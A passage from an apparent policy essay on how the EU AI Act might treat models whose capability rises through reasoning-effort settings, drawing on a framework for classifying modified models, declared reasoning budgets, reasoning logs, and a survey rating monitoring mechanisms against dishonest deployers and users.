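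The rule applies to companies that modify a model, and running a model for longer is not a modification in any ordinary sense. A lawyer could still argue that an elaborate search system changes the model's capabilities enough to count, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

The criterion can also miss changes that involve training. If an outside company turned someone else's model into a reasoning model with as little compute as DeepSeek used for R1, it would stay far below the one-third threshold.

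None of this applies when a provider changes its own model, because later versions still count as the same model. A model outside the category therefore stays outside by default, even if a new setting lets it reach the frontier.

### Would a test of behaviour count a new setting?

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose looking at how much a model's behaviour has changed. Their report is another study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre. They would estimate the capability levels of the original and altered models in four cognitive domains, then add up the differences without regard to sign:

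distance = |difference in domain 1| + … + |difference in domain 4|

The altered model could count as a new one if the distance exceeded a threshold that policymakers would choose. The following levels are invented.

| Version | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original at low effort | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | – |
| Same weights at high effort | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
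| Fine-tuned version at low effort | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 1, raising the effort would produce a "new model" but fine-tuning would not. If a provider raises the effort in two steps that each increase the levels by a total of 1, the sum puts the final version at a distance of 2 from the original. A regulator could therefore catch gradual increases by comparing each version with the original instead of the one just before it.

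Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing answers to individual questions. They use a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of a set of four-option questions right at low effort and 80 percent at high effort. Two independent models with those scores would both be right on 48 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on nearly 3 percent, so they would agree on about 51 percent. If the model's answers at the two settings agree on 70 percent, κ is about 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement. By this measure too, one set of weights can look like two rather different models. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability profile because the answer comparison depends more on which benchmarks the evaluator picks.

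Both measures would detect a large effect from effort, but Pacchiardi and colleagues probably wouldn't count a change in effort as a change to the model. They list several techniques that can improve performance without directly modifying the model, including better prompts, software that structures its reasoning, and generating several answers and choosing one. Effort settings are not on their list, but a token cap or an instruction such as "Reasoning: high" closely resembles these techniques. They also say that a chatbot's model doesn't change when the chatbot adapts to earlier messages, because only the input is different.

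They leave open how far parts of the surrounding system should count, so a regulator could use their measure without that exclusion. But a model with five effort settings might then count as several models, each with its own documentation. Customers would switch between legally distinct models whenever they changed the effort setting.

Even without that problem, the distance wouldn't show whether the model had reached the frontier. It doesn't distinguish gains from losses, and a weak model can change a lot and still be far behind. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not try to determine which changes would move a model into or out of the systemic-risk category.

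Their method could work better for deciding when to retest a model. For other kinds of change, such as storing the weights with less precision, they suggest varying the amount of change, measuring the effect on the capability profile, and setting a limit if the relationship is reliable. A regulator could do the same with token caps. If a tenfold increase in the cap usually shifted the profile substantially, the regulator would require a new comparison with the reference model after any increase of that size.

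### Declared budgets and reasoning logs

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call. This would help most when a provider raises its cap, because the Commission would learn of the new maximum and could decide whether to retest. Signed API specifications would show when customers got the setting, but not necessarily whether staff had used it earlier.

The declaration would show much less about how customers use the model, since they can combine answers from many calls. For open-weight models, a budget disclosed in the documentation could show what the developer recommends or tested, but not what budget anyone else uses.

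Caparelli Piochi also proposes that companies keep full reasoning logs for high-risk applications and give auditors access on request. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but this weakness matters less for checking effort, because an auditor can count the tokens whether or not the reasoning is accurate.

However, some reasoning leaves no text to count, such as when a model reasons in its internal numbers. Caparelli Piochi would require companies to disclose this. An agent's reasoning can also be scattered across hundreds of calls, several copies of the model and the results of its tools. Companies don't systematically keep all of these records, and without them an auditor would underestimate the effort behind a result.

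Logs kept only for high-risk applications would also not include frontier-level results in other products. Logging all use would raise serious privacy problems. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and considers it unresolved whether privacy law would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

### Which deployers would monitoring hold against?

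Ansari's survey of twenty ways to govern models in use includes several that could check reasoning effort. Its readiness ratings describe whether the underlying technology exists in commercial products, not whether a regulator could rely on it as evidence.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it could show or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | In use | How much text the model read and wrote |
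| Separate counts of reasoning tokens | In use | How much of the computation went into reasoning |
| Rate limits | In use | How much one customer can use in a given time |
| Access to reasoning text | In use | What the model wrote before answering |
| Attestation from secure hardware | About 2 to 3 years | Which model and software produced an answer |
| Certificates for each output | About 5 to 10 years | Which input, weights and secure setup produced an answer |
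| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 5 to 10 years | That a stated model produced an answer, without revealing its weights |

Access to reasoning text varies even among the companies that offer it. Ansari reports that Anthropic can return the raw text or a summary, while OpenAI provides only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in its own console but not through its API.

Attestation from secure hardware would be more useful for checking a declared budget, because the hardware produces a cryptographic record of the software it runs. If that software included the token cap, an outsider could check the cap without trusting the company's logs. Cloud companies already offer suitable hardware, but none of the four providers Ansari examined makes this kind of attestation available through its model API. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less private information, but producing them for a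 frontier model takes far too much computation.

In Ansari's analysis, a deployer is whoever runs the model and serves its answers. Ansari rated each mechanism against dishonest deployers with low, medium and high resources, 60 combinations in all. Ansari rated only 11 of these "adequate": nine against deployers with low resources, two against those with medium resources, and none against those with the resources of a state. The two at the medium level were attestation from secure hardware and cryptographic signatures on a model's tool calls.

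Neither kind of token count is among the 11. The mechanisms that measure reasoning effort most directly are therefore at best partly adequate wherever they apply to a dishonest deployer, whatever its size. They still work for ordinary supervision of companies that cooperate, but they can't settle a dispute in which the company's records are in doubt.

Monitoring works better against users. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against users with low resources, six against those with medium resources and three against those with high resources. These counts apply when a customer uses an honest provider's API to run an unusual number of attempts.

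The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample, but the check didn't test the ratings against dishonest deployers. The general pattern is still plausible, because a deployer that runs its own servers can change its own logs.

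When someone runs open weights on a private computer, there is no shared system to monitor. Ansari would rely on controls on the chips instead. Users who rent chips leave more evidence, because the cloud company can see how much they use. Goemans and colleagues discuss monitoring for unusual patterns of computation, but doubt that dangerous uses would reliably stand out from ordinary heavy use. Even an accurate record of chip use wouldn't show which model a customer ran or whether its answers matched the frontier.

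### Should later increases be a matter for systems and deployers?

One response is to keep the model's classification unchanged and regulate whoever adds the extra effort. A company that builds a search system knows how much computation the system uses and for what purpose, while the model's provider can't foresee every method its customers will invent. Goemans and colleagues argue that a company whose system greatly improves on the base model is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. Providers would also avoid a new dispute over classification every time a customer found a better technique.

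The Act already covers some of these cases. A change to a high-risk AI system counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that greatly increases the reasoning effort of a system for screening job applicants might need a new assessment.

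But that rule applies to systems because of their particular high-risk uses, not their capability. A general coding agent that finds software flaws could fall outside it, however much computation its owner added. The model's provider has the duties to evaluate the model for systemic risk and protect its weights. A company building on the model takes on those duties only if it becomes a provider itself. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the most capable systems would be hard to identify among so many. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from sharing responsibility with its customers, but they argue for adding rules for systems while keeping the rules for models.

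The proposal also makes little sense when the provider itself raises the cap or releases a setting it had held back, because nobody downstream has done anything and the provider has the information needed to reassess the model. When the same company provides the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both, so it could look at them together.

Responsibility for a change in available effort should depend on who controls the change. If the provider increases the effort, the model should be compared with the frontier again. If a customer builds their own search system, the customer should normally be responsible for it, unless the method becomes common enough to change what the model can do for many users. Neither rule works well for open-weight models after release, because the developer no longer controls them and many users will never identify themselves. For these models, the Commission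 would have to assume a generous compute budget from the start and repeat the test as the model gets cheaper to run.
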